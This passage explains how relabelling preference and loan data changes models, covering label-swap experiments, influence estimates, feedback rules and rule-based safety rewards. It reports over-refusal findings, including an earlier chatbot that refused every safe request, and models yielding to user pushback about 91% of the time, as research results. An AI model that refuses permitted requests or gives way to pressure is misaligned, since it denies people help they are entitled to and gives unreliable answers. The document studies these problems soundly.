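The record of a relabelling should show what changed, who changed it and why. For *Classroom Final Exam* (2026), a test built from university course questions, the reviewing software linked every edit and decision to an item and a reviewer. *HLE-Verified* also records which part of a question changed and what kind of error it contained. An entry for the cold-remedy response might look like this:

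| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item and dataset version | Response 2281, changed between versions 1.4 and 1.5 |
| Old label and its source | Safe, by a 3–2 vote under guideline 2.3 |
| Why the company rechecked it | Random audit |
| What reviewers saw first | The conversation and guideline 2.4, without the old label |
| Separate answers | Unsafe, unsafe, can't decide |
| Evidence | Leaflets for three common cold-and-flu capsules |
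| How they settled it | Discussion, with one reviewer still undecided |
| New label | Unsafe |
| Reason for the change | New guideline covers missing warnings |

Only the random audit items can be used to estimate the error rate, so the reason for choosing each item matters. The reviewers' separate answers show how much they disagreed before they talked. *MisleadQA* publishes its annotators' judgements from before adjudication, including the one split decision. It keeps the disputed item in the released test so that earlier results still refer to the same questions. Epoch AI changed its test but kept the old version available and listed how many problems it had corrected and removed.

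Recording the reason for each label change separates corrected mistakes from changes in the rules. For the bank's 24-year-old applicant, the reason should be recorded as "minimum age lowered", not "error". Otherwise, an auditor who counted the changed labels might conclude that the loan officer had made hundreds of mistakes.

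## Tracing what relabelled items do to a model

A relabelling log records how many labels a company changed and why, but not how the changes affected the model. The number of wrong labels is a poor predictor of that effect, because a few hundred mistakes in the same direction may teach a model the opposite of what people want, while thousands of random mistakes may barely affect it.

### Why counting wrong labels isn't enough

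Suppose that 95% of careful annotators would prefer a response that warns about paracetamol to one that doesn't. If a share f of their labels flips at random, the file will show a weaker preference:

observed preference = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f

If the true preference p is 0.95, randomly flipping 25% of the labels lowers the observed preference to 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.725. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a gap of 0.97 between the two responses' scores, down from 2.94. The reward model becomes much less confident, but it still scores the response with the warning higher. Random flips can reverse a preference only if they affect more than half of the labels.

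Suppose missing warnings are the issue in 10% of the pairs, and 60% of the labels on those pairs are flipped because most annotators don't know what is in the capsules. Every other label is correct.

| | Random errors | Errors on one kind of pair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in the whole dataset | 25% | 6% |
| How a preference of 0.95 appears | 0.725 everywhere | 0.41 on pairs about missing warnings |
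| Gap in scores | 0.97 | −0.36 on those pairs |
| Response the model favours | With the warning | Without the warning |

The second dataset has about a quarter as many errors, but it teaches the model to prefer the dangerous response.

Random errors still do some harm. They would make a weak preference of 0.55 appear as 0.525, which takes about four times as many labels to tell apart from an even split. The calculation assumes that the model learns about each kind of pair separately. A real model might apply what it learned from the other 90% of pairs to missing warnings, which would weaken the reversal. It might also carry the mistake over to other subjects. We can find out which happens only by training models on altered labels.

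### What swapped labels did to two reward models

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of 160,800 training pairs from Anthropic's early preference data. Wu then trained two reward models on each version, one with 86 million parameters and one with two billion, and repeated the training with several random seeds, the starting numbers for the chance elements of training.

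Developers usually judge a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it gives the higher score to the response that the annotator chose. On 8,552 test pairs with their original labels, the smaller model's accuracy fell like this:

| Training labels swapped | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

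The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses shrank much faster. Swapping 16.3% of labels halved the gap for the smaller model, and swapping 32.6% halved it for the larger one. Wu concludes that the damage doesn't show up in the usual accuracy measure.

That is true of the gap. By the formula above, flipping about 15% of the labels would halve the gap for a preference of 0.95. But the result is less alarming than it sounds, because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, and random flips mostly leave that order unchanged. Lower confidence is also appropriate when a model's labels contradict each other.

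To test whether the smaller gap mattered in use, Wu had a chatbot write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model selected the response it scored highest, and the model trained on the original labels then scored the selections. The original model's selections scored 0.335 higher than a random response. This gain shrank as the share of swapped labels rose, and it vanished at 50%. The test favours the original model, because its selections were evaluated with its own scores. The result at 50% is also expected, because labels that are half swapped contain no information.

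The top score from every reward model, even the one trained on 50% swaps, rose when there were more responses to choose from, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first eight. A developer who watched only that score would see steady progress even with a useless reward model. The 50% model's scores still followed a pattern, tending to be higher for longer responses, with a rank correlation of 0.39.

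Wu also tested non-random errors by swapping either the 30% of pairs with the largest gaps or the 30% with the smallest. Swapping the close pairs nearly destroyed what both models had learned, while swapping the clear ones left most of it intact. The smaller model reversed its preference on 40% of test pairs with the close pairs swapped and 23% with the clear ones swapped. Wu attributes this to close pairs providing most of what a reward model learns. This is surprising, because a mistaken label pushes the scores harder on a clear pair than on a close one. Other researchers should repeat the test before companies use it to decide which labels to check.

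### Whether annotators notice a swapped label

The same paper examines whether annotators notice such swaps. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of responses. After some choices, a new page showed the response they had picked and asked them to justify it. On four pairs per person, the page instead showed the response they had not picked, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

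Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants noticed none. One participant had chosen a response that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The participant was then shown a response that called Lucifer itself a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

However, most people didn't clearly adopt the swapped choice as their own. Of the 200 justifications, only 42 drew on the response shown on the page, 69 matched the response the person had really chosen, 71 were too vague to trace and 18 pointed out the swap. The page also showed just one response, so people had to remember the other.

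The 91% is not an error rate for preference data, because the experimenter made the swaps and the participants' original clicks were still on record. The experiment shows that asking annotators to confirm their labels is a poor way to catch faults in the software that stores them. Wu mentions one such fault, a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. People found the bug only by inspecting the data months after its release, and correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

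Language models aren't a reliable replacement for these annotators. Wu calmly told 15 models that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. When the experimenter instead openly disagreed with their choice, a typical model gave in about 91% of the time.

### Flipping one kind of preference on purpose

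The most direct evidence that a small, targeted relabelling can change a model comes from Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*. They developed a method for finding out what annotators in a dataset tend to prefer without guessing in advance:

1. **Compare the responses.** Software turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtracts one list from the other.
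2. **Find recurring differences.** A small network called a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild these lists from 32 features, using about four for each pair.
3. **Name the features.** A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what sets the responses apart. A second model uses only that description to label 300 other pairs. The team drops the feature if these labels don't match its values.
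4. **Relate the features to the choices.** A statistical model estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

The team applied this method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with one correct answer, such as maths problems. The features captured 67% of a full reward model's advantage over guessing. In one dataset, some annotators had written down their reasons, which the method never used. About 60% of those reasons matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

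The strongest preference in data from LMArena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two chatbot responses, was against refusals, which were 31 percentage points less likely to win. In the pairs the researchers read where this feature was strong, one response had correctly refused a toxic request and the other had often produced unsafe content. In Anthropic's early data, by contrast, a response that went along with a violent or illegal request was 14 percentage points less likely to win, so a developer who mixed the two datasets would train a reward model on contradictory preferences.

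Movva and colleagues then took the Arena pairs with the strongest refusal feature and flipped up to 1,000 labels, so that the refusal became the preferred response. They trained reward models with about three billion parameters separately on the original and altered data. On the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a public test for reward models, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model trained on the original labels had learned to favour unsafe responses, much like the reversed preference in the table above. Scores on other subjects, including mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the margin of error.

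Several things limit what a company can conclude from this. The new model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. The team used a feature to choose which labels to flip, and nobody judged the 1,000 pairs one by one, so some of the refusals newly labelled "preferred" may have been unnecessary. The team also tested only the reward model. A chatbot trained with it might refuse more harmless requests, which a single safety score wouldn't measure.

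Arena's visitors may have known exactly what they wanted and voted for it, so the flips didn't necessarily correct mistakes. Movva and colleagues call these preferences misaligned, and most developers would agree about toxic content. But flipping the votes overrides the annotators' values, so the log should record it as a change of policy.

A feature can also be misleading if nobody reads the items behind it. In another dataset, responses that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Most of those annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, and the examples suggested that they disliked the topic because it was irrelevant to the question. A company that flipped these labels to make its chatbot promote sustainability might get one that brings up recycling in answers to unrelated questions.

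Relabelling affects the test results too, because developers use Arena votes to rank chatbots. Flipping the refusal labels changed the ratings of 16 of 30 chatbots by at least 50 points on Arena's scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Estimating the effect of one label without retraining

Retraining a model after every change would be far too expensive if a company wanted to know the effect of each of its 10,000 labels. An influence estimate is a shortcut that uses the model the company already has. It needs a validation set, a separate collection of items whose labels the company trusts. The calculation is

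influence = −(validation gradient) × (inverse curvature) × (item gradient)

The item gradient describes how the training item pushes each of the model's parameters. The inverse curvature describes how far the parameters would move in response, given how strongly the rest of the data constrains them. The validation gradient describes how that move would change the model's error on the validation set. A positive result means that giving the item more weight would increase that error, so its label may be harmful.

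A small example shows how accurate this estimate can be. Suppose a reward model learns only one number, the amount a warning adds to a response's score. Annotators chose the response with the warning in six of its ten training pairs. The best value is then 0.41, which gives a response with the warning a 60% chance of being chosen. If the company flips one of the other four labels, the estimated rise in the value is 1/(10 × 0.6 × 0.4), or 0.42. Retraining on the new labels, with seven choices out of ten for the warning, gives a rise of 0.44.

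The exact calculation is impossible for a language model. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained about 42 million parameters in their reward model, and the full curvature table would need a row and a column for each. They instead averaged much simpler calculations, one for each training item, and compressed each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000. For 100,000 preference pairs, the compression took 11.1 hours and the rest of the calculation took 92 seconds.

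They tested the method on 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's data after planting errors in the labels. In one version they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses, and in another 4.17% to favour flattery. Given one flipped label and one untouched label picked at random, the method scores the flipped one higher 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery. Other ways of scoring suspicious labels reached about 62% at best.

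Catching 80% of errors can still mean a lot of wasted checking when errors are rare. For the length errors, the company would also have to flag about a third of the untouched labels. One in seven of the roughly 5,500 flagged pairs would be a planted error.

The results also depend heavily on the validation set. For the length errors, Min and colleagues used pairs in which annotators had preferred the shorter response. With pairs in which annotators had preferred the longer one, the 80% fell to 20%, so the method mostly ranked the untouched labels as more harmful than the planted errors. With short preferred responses from a different dataset, the figure was 62%. Around 50 validation items were enough if they were well chosen. The choice of validation set in effect determines what counts as harm, so a set with no questions about shared ingredients would be little use for finding bad labels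 on cold remedies.

Min and colleagues then looked for errors they hadn't planted. Four people, two of them from the research team, judged the 100 original labels with the most harmful scores and 100 random ones, without knowing which were which.

| Labels checked | Judged wrong | Judged correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 for length | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Random 100 for length | 13 | 69 | 18 |
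| Top 100 for flattery | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Random 100 for flattery | 33 | 59 | 8 |

The method clearly found more disputed labels than random selection would. Calling a label "wrong" here means only that the new judges preferred the other response, and people often disagree about this dataset. The gain was much smaller for flattery, where a third of the randomly chosen labels already looked wrong.

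When the team flipped the most harmful labels in the data with planted length errors and retrained the model, its accuracy rose on pairs with a short preferred response but fell on pairs with a long one.

| Training data | Short response preferred | Long response preferred |
|---|---|---|
| With planted errors | 49.9% | 44.9% |
| After flipping 3.28% of labels | 54.5% | 42.8% |
| After flipping 6.56% | 59.4% | 40.8% |
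| After flipping 9.84% | 64.1% | 38.1% |
| Original labels, without planted errors | 58.5% | 41.8% |

With 9.84% of the labels flipped, the model favoured short responses more than a model trained on the original labels did. Min and colleagues suggest that the extra flips also removed errors in the original labels, but the model may equally have acquired a new bias towards short responses. Averaged across the two columns, weighted by the number of pairs in each, even the accuracy of the model trained on the original labels was only about 49%, no better than chance. The figures therefore show which way the flips shifted the model's preferences, but not that they made the model accurate.

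In a final experiment, a simulated expert guided simulated non-experts. They all chose between responses by adding up scores for correctness, coherence, complexity and length, but gave these qualities different weights. The expert labelled 432 pairs and each non-expert labelled 8,218. Influence estimates showed which of a non-expert's labels clashed with the expert's, and a program used these estimates to adjust the non-expert's weights. Agreement with the expert rose by an average of 15.8 points, from about 73%.

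No people took part in the experiment, and both sides always gave a response the same score for correctness. The method could therefore help an annotator who cares too much about length. The experiment doesn't show that it could help an annotator who doesn't know that the capsules contain paracetamol, because that person would get the correctness score wrong.

### Why estimates fail for large models and groups of items

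Influence estimates rely on the assumption that training continued until no small change could improve the model, but developers of large models usually stop earlier. Training the same model again with a different seed can also change an item's effect. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) presents an estimate that allows for this randomness and uses it to detect planted items that steered the opinions of a model with eight billion parameters.

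*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest controlled test of influence estimates. The team removed all sentences with a certain grammatical pattern, or about a certain fact, from a model's training text and checked that a model trained without them failed on related test sentences. They then checked whether influence estimates for the model trained on the full text pointed to the removed sentences.

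The share of the ten most influential sentences that contained the tested pattern varied widely. It was up to 86% for phrases such as "there are few cars", but at most 35% for facts and 30% for words such as "himself". A simple keyword search found the sentences containing those words perfectly. Many of the other influential sentences were still relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for a test of "the boy hurt himself". The models were small, the team trained each with a single seed, and the test used ordinary text rather than preference labels. Even so, the results are a good reason not to treat a list of influential items as a list of causes.

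Groups of items cause further trouble, which matters because relabelling usually changes many labels at once. The standard method adds up the separate estimates. In the example with ten pairs, this works for one flip but gets steadily worse:

| Labels flipped | Estimated rise in the value of a warning | Rise after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.79 |
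| 4 | 1.67 | No limit |

After four flips every annotator prefers the warning, so nothing in the data stops the value from growing. The sum of the items' separate estimates can also be too high. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that two near-identical items may each look valuable, although adding both has roughly the same effect as adding one. They compared summed estimates for groups of similar items with real retraining on six combinations of dataset and model. The rankings from the two methods matched well in the easiest case and hardly at all in the harder ones.

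Heo and colleagues also used summed influence to choose 5% of about 270,000 training examples for an eight-billion-parameter model. Models trained on these examples averaged 57.3 across seven tests, while models trained on randomly chosen examples averaged 63.0. A version of the method that accounted for overlap between the examples reached 66.9, so better estimates are possible.

A sum near zero can also mislead, because large effects can cancel out. If the bank relabels 200 applications, half of the changes might make its model much more generous and the other half much stricter. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, found that estimates tended to be less accurate for groups with more of this variation that the sum hides. They used small models and compared the estimates with a more exact calculation, not with full retraining.

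Checking influence estimates properly takes a lot of computing. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) describes training 270 small models with different groups of data removed, and warns that even a successful check doesn't mean the scores predict the size of an effect. For now, influence estimates are best for choosing which labels to look at first, and they can't replace retraining as evidence of what a relabelling did.

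### How far the wrong labels could matter

Sometimes a company knows roughly how many labels are wrong but not which ones. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, ask which of a model's decisions could change if the errors fell in the most damaging places. They answer this exactly for linear models, whose score for a new applicant is a weighted sum of the training labels:

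score = z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + … + zₙyₙ

Each y is a past label, +1 for "approve" and −1 for "refuse". Each z depends on the details of the new and past applicants, but not on the labels. The model approves the applicant if the score is above zero. To find the worst case, a program flips the labels that would move the score furthest towards the other decision, up to the number that might be wrong. If the score still doesn't cross zero, that many wrong labels could not change the decision.

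If 1% of labels may be wrong, the prediction could change for 49.3% of test cases in a dataset about whether people earn more than $50,000, and for 38.7% in one about home loans. If only 0.1% of labels may be wrong, 8.9% of the income predictions could change.

These are worst-case rather than expected rates. The program chooses a different set of bad labels for each person, so no single set of errors would change half of the predictions. Suppose 1,000 past labels each count for 0.001 and an applicant's score is 0.015. Flipping the ten most damaging labels lowers the score by 0.02, which changes the decision to a refusal. Ten random flips mostly cancel out and have about a 1% chance of changing the decision.

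The range becomes much narrower when a company knows what kind of errors to expect. No prediction was safe when Meyer and colleagues assumed that any 12% of the income labels could be wrong, but over 60% were safe when they allowed only changes from high to low income among white people, who made up more than 80% of the data. A company that suspects pay discrimination could assume either that women's recorded salaries are too low or that men's are too high, and the two assumptions put different people's predictions in doubt. Even without such assumptions, predictions about women were less secure than those about men in four of the five US states the researchers compared.

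The bank could use this method to find applicants whose result depends on a few old labels and send those cases to a loan officer. The exact method doesn't work for a chatbot, because a chatbot's responses aren't a simple sum of its training labels.

### A before-and-after test

To find out what a relabelling really did, a company has to train the model on both versions of the labels and compare the results:

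1. **Change only the labels.** Use the same items, model and settings for both versions. Otherwise the company can't tell whether a difference came from the labels.
2. **Set aside separate test items.** People who didn't take part in the relabelling should judge them under the current guideline. If the test uses labels from the old or the new version, it will favour the model trained on that version.
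3. **Train with several seeds.** Five for each version is a reasonable start. If the results with the new labels fall within the range of the old ones, the difference may be luck.
4. **Compare by kind of item.** Report the relabelled kind, similar items and everything else separately. Include the gaps between scores as well as accuracy.
5. **Add a control.** Flip the same number of randomly chosen labels and train again. This shows whether the effect came from these particular labels.
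6. **Test the final behaviour.** If the model is a reward model, use it to train or steer a chatbot, and have people judge the responses, including those on subjects that the relabelling didn't touch.

Wu provides some support for using several seeds. A comparison using five seeds detected swaps in 10% of the labels, even though accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Comparing one model from each version detected them 64% of the time. Wu notes that developers rarely have a clean dataset to compare with. A company that has just relabelled its data at least has two versions to compare, though both may contain errors.

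Suppose the chatbot company relabels its medicine responses and gets these invented results, averaged over five seeds:

| Kind of test pair | Share of the test | Accuracy with old labels | Accuracy with new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A needed warning is missing | 4% | 41% | 72% |
| No warning is needed | 6% | 83% | 74% |
| Everything else | 90% | 68% | 68% |
| All pairs | 100% | 67.8% | 68.5% |

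The relabelling has barely changed the overall figure, but it has had two large effects. The reward model now detects most of the missing warnings, and it has also begun to favour unnecessary warnings. The company could add pairs in which the better response has no warning, then repeat the test.

Training the newest chatbots several times would cost too much for most purposes. A company can run the test on its reward model or a smaller chatbot instead, though a larger one may react differently. The bank has an easier job, because a loan model may take only minutes to train. After changing the old refusals, it should compare decisions for applicants aged 21 to 24 with steady incomes, those of the same age with heavy debts, those under 21, and those 25 or over. Approvals should rise in the first group. If they also rise among those with heavy debts, the bank probably changed some refusals that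 had nothing to do with age.

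## Writing a rule instead of relabelling items one by one

The bank's new policy fits in one sentence, so people may not need to apply it to old records one at a time. The bank could write a feedback rule, an explicit statement that records meeting certain conditions should receive a certain label, and have a program apply it. Movva and colleagues also flipped labels in bulk, but they relied on a feature that software had estimated, whereas the bank's rule would rely on an applicant's age, which anyone can check.

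### The loan policy both ways

Suppose the bank has 10,000 records, including 240 refusals of applicants aged 21 to 24 from before the policy changed. Of these applicants, 150 had steady jobs and modest debts, and the bank would approve them today. The other 90 had heavy debts or irregular work.

Five loan officers could divide the 240 refusals between them and decide each one again. If each officer is right 95% of the time, about 12 of the new labels will be wrong. The officers may also apply different standards. One might treat debt payments of 30% of income as heavy, while another allows 45%.

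Alternatively, one officer could write this rule:

IF age is at least 21 AND age is under 25 AND time in current job is at least 12 months AND debt payments are under 30% of income, THEN approve.

The rule covers 400 of the 10,000 records. Officers had already approved 250 of these applicants under the new policy, so the rule changes 150 labels.

| What an auditor wants to know | Five people relabel by hand | One feedback rule |
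|---|---|---|
| Which labels changed? | Compare the old and new files | Compare the files, then rerun the rule and see whether it makes the same 150 changes |
| Why did they change? | Read each officer's reason, if anyone recorded it | Read the rule's conditions, which are the same for all 150 |
| Do two instructions conflict? | Look for records that two officers labelled differently | Check whether one applicant could meet two rules that give different labels |
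| Does the model comply? | Ask people to judge new test applicants | Count how many covered test applicants the model approves |

The rule avoids scattered mistakes, but a mistake in the rule itself affects every record it covers. If the officer had forgotten the condition about debts, the program might also have approved 60 of the 90 applicants whom the bank still wants to refuse. That is five times as many errors as the five officers made, and all of them are mistaken approvals. The officer can easily correct them by adding the missing condition and running the rule again.

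### How FROTE turns a rule into training data

Relabelling 150 records may not change the model much, especially if most young people never applied. FROTE (Alkan et al., 2022) creates extra records that follow the rule and retrains the model on them. It works with any training program that takes labelled records and produces a model.

A rule's IF part joins conditions with AND, and each condition compares one attribute with a value. The THEN part usually gives one label, but if the expert is unsure, it can give probabilities instead, such as an 80% chance of "approve". The expert can start from a set of rules that software generates to describe the existing model's behaviour, then edit the ones that mention age.

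A rule's coverage is the set of records that meet its conditions, whatever their current labels. Two rules conflict if their coverage overlaps and they give different labels. Suppose another officer writes a rule refusing anyone who has lived at their address for less than six months, and 30 of the 400 applicants had recently moved. Alkan and colleagues suggest three ways to resolve the conflict:

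- Exclude the 30 applicants from both rules.
- Write a new rule for them that mixes the two labels, such as a 50% chance of "approve".
- Ask the two officers to agree on a label.

Excluding the applicants is quick, but some of them would keep refusals made under the old policy. A mixed label may suit a forecast, but it makes little sense for a policy, since the bank presumably doesn't want to approve loans at random. The officers would have to discuss the policy to establish what it is.

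FROTE then has to balance following the rule against making good predictions for everyone else. Alkan and colleagues express this as a loss to reduce. Turned round so that higher is better, it is

score = share covered × agreement with the rule + share not covered × performance on everyone else

Agreement is the proportion of applicants covered by the rule who get the rule's label from the model. Performance on the other applicants is an F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1. In this invented example, retraining makes the model follow the rule much more often but slightly worsens its other predictions.

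| | Agreement with the rule | Performance on everyone else | Score with actual shares (4% and 96%) | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.792 | 0.700 |
| Retrained model | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.787 | 0.865 |

If the bank weighted the two groups by their actual shares of applicants, it would keep the original model, because a small loss on 96% of applicants outweighs a large gain on 4%. If it weighted them equally, it would choose the retrained model. Alkan and colleagues used equal weights while generating data because their method has no information about how many future applicants a rule will cover. A bank should choose the weights deliberately, since they determine how many errors in other decisions it will accept to put the new policy into effect.

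The whole procedure works like this:

1. Relabel the covered records that contradict the rule, or remove them, if the bank allows changes to its old data. Train a model and calculate its score.
2. Pick some covered records. For each one, pick one of the five most similar records that the rule also covers.
3. Create a new record between the two. A 22-year-old earning $30,000 and a 24-year-old earning $34,000 might produce a 23-year-old earning $32,000. For categories, such as type of job, use the most common value among the similar records. Take the label from the rule.
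4. Retrain the model with the new records and recalculate the score. Keep the new records if the score has improved, and discard them if it hasn't.
5. Repeat until the program reaches a limit on new records or on rounds of training. The experiments allowed up to 200 rounds.

If a rule covers fewer than six records, FROTE temporarily drops some of the rule's conditions to find similar records, then makes sure that the new records it generates meet the full rule.

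Alkan and colleagues tested FROTE on eight public datasets. It nearly always did better than relabelling alone, especially when the training data contained few or no records covered by the rule, as at a bank where young people never applied. One average gain over the original model reached 0.056, but many were below 0.01.

They also compared FROTE with Overlay, an earlier method that patches a model's predictions without retraining it. One version of Overlay alters the details of a case the rule covers before passing them to the old model. The other ignores the model and returns the rule's label. On a breast cancer dataset, FROTE raised the score by 0.030 to 0.041, depending on the type of model. Altering the details changed it by −0.008 to +0.006, and returning the rule's label lowered it by 0.207 to 0.237.

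That large fall is puzzling. A patch that always returns the rule's label should agree with the rule every time and leave all other predictions unchanged, so its score shouldn't fall at all. Alkan and colleagues suggest that the rules were too far from the model's existing behaviour, but this doesn't explain the fall. Overlay may have applied its patches to different records from those the score counted as covered. The comparison with relabelling alone is therefore better evidence for FROTE than the comparison with Overlay. Retraining still has a practical advantage, because a system with many patches becomes hard to maintain.

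FROTE is designed for tables whose columns people can understand. A rule can refer to an applicant's age, but not to a chatbot's careful tone unless somebody first turns tone into a column. The experiments also used rules that software had altered at random, so they don't show how well experts write rules. FROTE assumes that the rule is right, and a high agreement score shows only that the model's predictions match it. An auditor therefore needs to know who wrote a rule and what they knew, as with a label.

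### Rules for chatbot responses

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) had a language model fill in the missing columns. They broke a safety policy into yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user", and wrote rules to rank the combinations. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, a polite refusal ranked above a judgemental one, and both ranked above complying.

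A second language model, the grader, estimates the probability p that each statement is true of a response. The total reward is

reward model's score + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

A program chooses the weights w so that responses that rank higher under the policy also get higher totals. Suppose a reward model gives 2.0 to the cold-remedy response and 1.5 to one that tells the user to check the ingredients. The company adds the statement "tells the user to check for shared ingredients" with a weight of 1.5, and the grader gives it a probability of 10% for the first response and 90% for the second. The totals are then 2.15 and 2.85, so the safer response ranks higher.

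This method still needs human labels. The researchers labelled 518 responses themselves to test and improve the grader's instructions. The largest grader was correct on 93.6% of the statements, but the smallest was correct on only 43.8%.

The team compared three chatbots trained on human data about helpfulness. Two also received safety training, one from human labels and the other from rules. Researchers who knew the policy well judged the responses without knowing which chatbot had written them.

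| Safety training | Avoided unsafe content | Did not refuse safe requests | Combined F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The combined score weights avoiding unsafe content and avoiding needless refusals equally. On that score, even the chatbot with no safety training beat the one trained on human labels. A company that worried mainly about dangerous advice could reasonably prefer the human labels.

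An earlier version trained on human labels refused every safe request in the test. Mu and colleagues traced this to the mix of examples in the data. Annotators had given high ratings to good refusals of unsafe requests, but only a third of the safe requests came with a refusal they had rated poorly. The reward model was therefore trained on about three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The team fixed this by adding bad refusals by hand. This could have happened even if every label was right, so an auditor who only looked for wrong labels could have missed the cause.

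Annotators had also favoured responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't help users elsewhere. If a rule has such a problem, a developer can rewrite a statement in it, and the change applies to all the data at once. With human labels, the developer may have to discard some and collect more. But Mu and colleagues expect rules to be harder to write for subjective tasks, such as judging an essay. They suggest using rules for specific requirements, such as avoiding slang, and human preferences for qualities such as coherence.

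### When principles conflict or don't decide

Many developers write broader principles, such as "be helpful" or "avoid harm", and leave annotators or models to apply them. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, examined how often a set of principles settles which of two responses is better. They distinguished three situations:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours a response, and none favours the other.
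- **Conflict:** at least two principles favour different responses.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either response.

The team took 21 principles from another project and asked GPT-4o which response each principle favoured in pairs from two public safety datasets, Anthropic's early harmlessness data and PKU-SafeRLHF. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. Where there was a consensus, the human label contradicted it 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14–20% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF.

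Buyl and colleagues call these contradictions arbitrary, which is too strong. Neither dataset came with a complete list of principles, so the annotators weren't trying to apply these 21. GPT-4o may also have misjudged what some principles favoured. Choosing between the same responses in Anthropic's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted the consensus 9.3% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 15.6%. GPT-4o did so less than 1% of the time, but it had produced the consensus.

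The team also worked out which principles usually took priority when two conflicted. In Anthropic's data, annotators tended to put rejecting cruelty above being helpful, but no principle took priority every time. Reward models trained on the labels learned fairly similar priorities, ordering 14% and 21% of pairs of principles differently from the annotators. For the chatbots trained with those reward models, the figures were 71% and 44%, slightly higher than before that training. This suggests that priorities can get lost between the labels and the chatbot. However, one chatbot contradicted the consensus about two-thirds of the time, which is worse than guessing, so it may just have been bad at comparing responses.

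Adding principles can settle some pairs that no principle covered before, but it also creates new conflicts. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that no list can remove the need for interpretation, and that developers should record why one principle overrode another, much as a judge gives reasons. This would add little work for a company that already logs its adjudications. Razeghi also points out that a file of response pairs can't be used to measure how often a chatbot would do something that neither response does. In the cold-remedy case, the best response may be to ask which capsules the user has, and the pair may not include a response that asks.

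### How consistently models apply written rules

Longer documents also leave room for interpretation. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve costs. Three models from different companies judged whether responses followed OpenAI's published model specification. Each pair of judges agreed about 70% of the time, and the kappa for all three was 0.42. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the specification.

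Zhang and colleagues also looked for requests where all five of the OpenAI models they tested broke the specification. This happened in 9.7% of cases where the models' responses differed most and 0.7% of cases where they differed least. They argue that when such varied responses all fail, the specification is probably at fault, and they found direct contradictions in it. This is a useful way to find bad rules, although models from one company could also all fail because they share a weakness.

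A bank might want to test a chatbot against financial regulations. In *BMMS*, Rhodes and Singer (2026) extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven documents and had three models vote on whether an AI assistant could obey or break each one in a single response. The models accepted 68% of the obligations in AI companies' specifications but only about 25% of those in financial conduct rules, many of which concern how a firm organises itself. A human expert agreed with 94.4% of the acceptances for company specifications and 50.0% for analytical guidance, such as reports on banking. The expert checked only 60 obligations, so the 50.0% figure is based on very few cases.

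Rhodes and Singer then measured how well several models complied, using three different judges. The ranking of the models stayed the same, but one model's score varied by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. An auditor can therefore trust a ranking of models more than a claim that a model is "80% compliant".

### Using expert time to improve the rules

People often struggle to improve written instructions without known answers to check them against. In *Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025), 20 people wrote instructions for a model that rated the sentiment of tweets, looked at its labels and revised their instructions. After at least four rounds, only nine had improved the model's accuracy, measured against labels that the participants themselves gave at the end, and some had made it worse. The paper recommends labelling at least a few items by hand before starting.

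A later study suggests that experts may contribute more by judging difficult cases than by editing the rules. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, worked with two education experts who had spent six months on a codebook, a guideline that defines each label. It covered 29 things that a tutor might do in a lesson. The team went back to the first version of the codebook and had six language models use it to label 6,595 remarks by tutors. The experts then tried three ways of improving it, all based on remarks that the models had labelled differently:

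- They checked and edited a model's proposed changes to the codebook.
- They answered a model's questions about unclear distinctions, and the model revised the codebook.
- They each labelled 60 disputed remarks and explained their choices, and the model revised the codebook.
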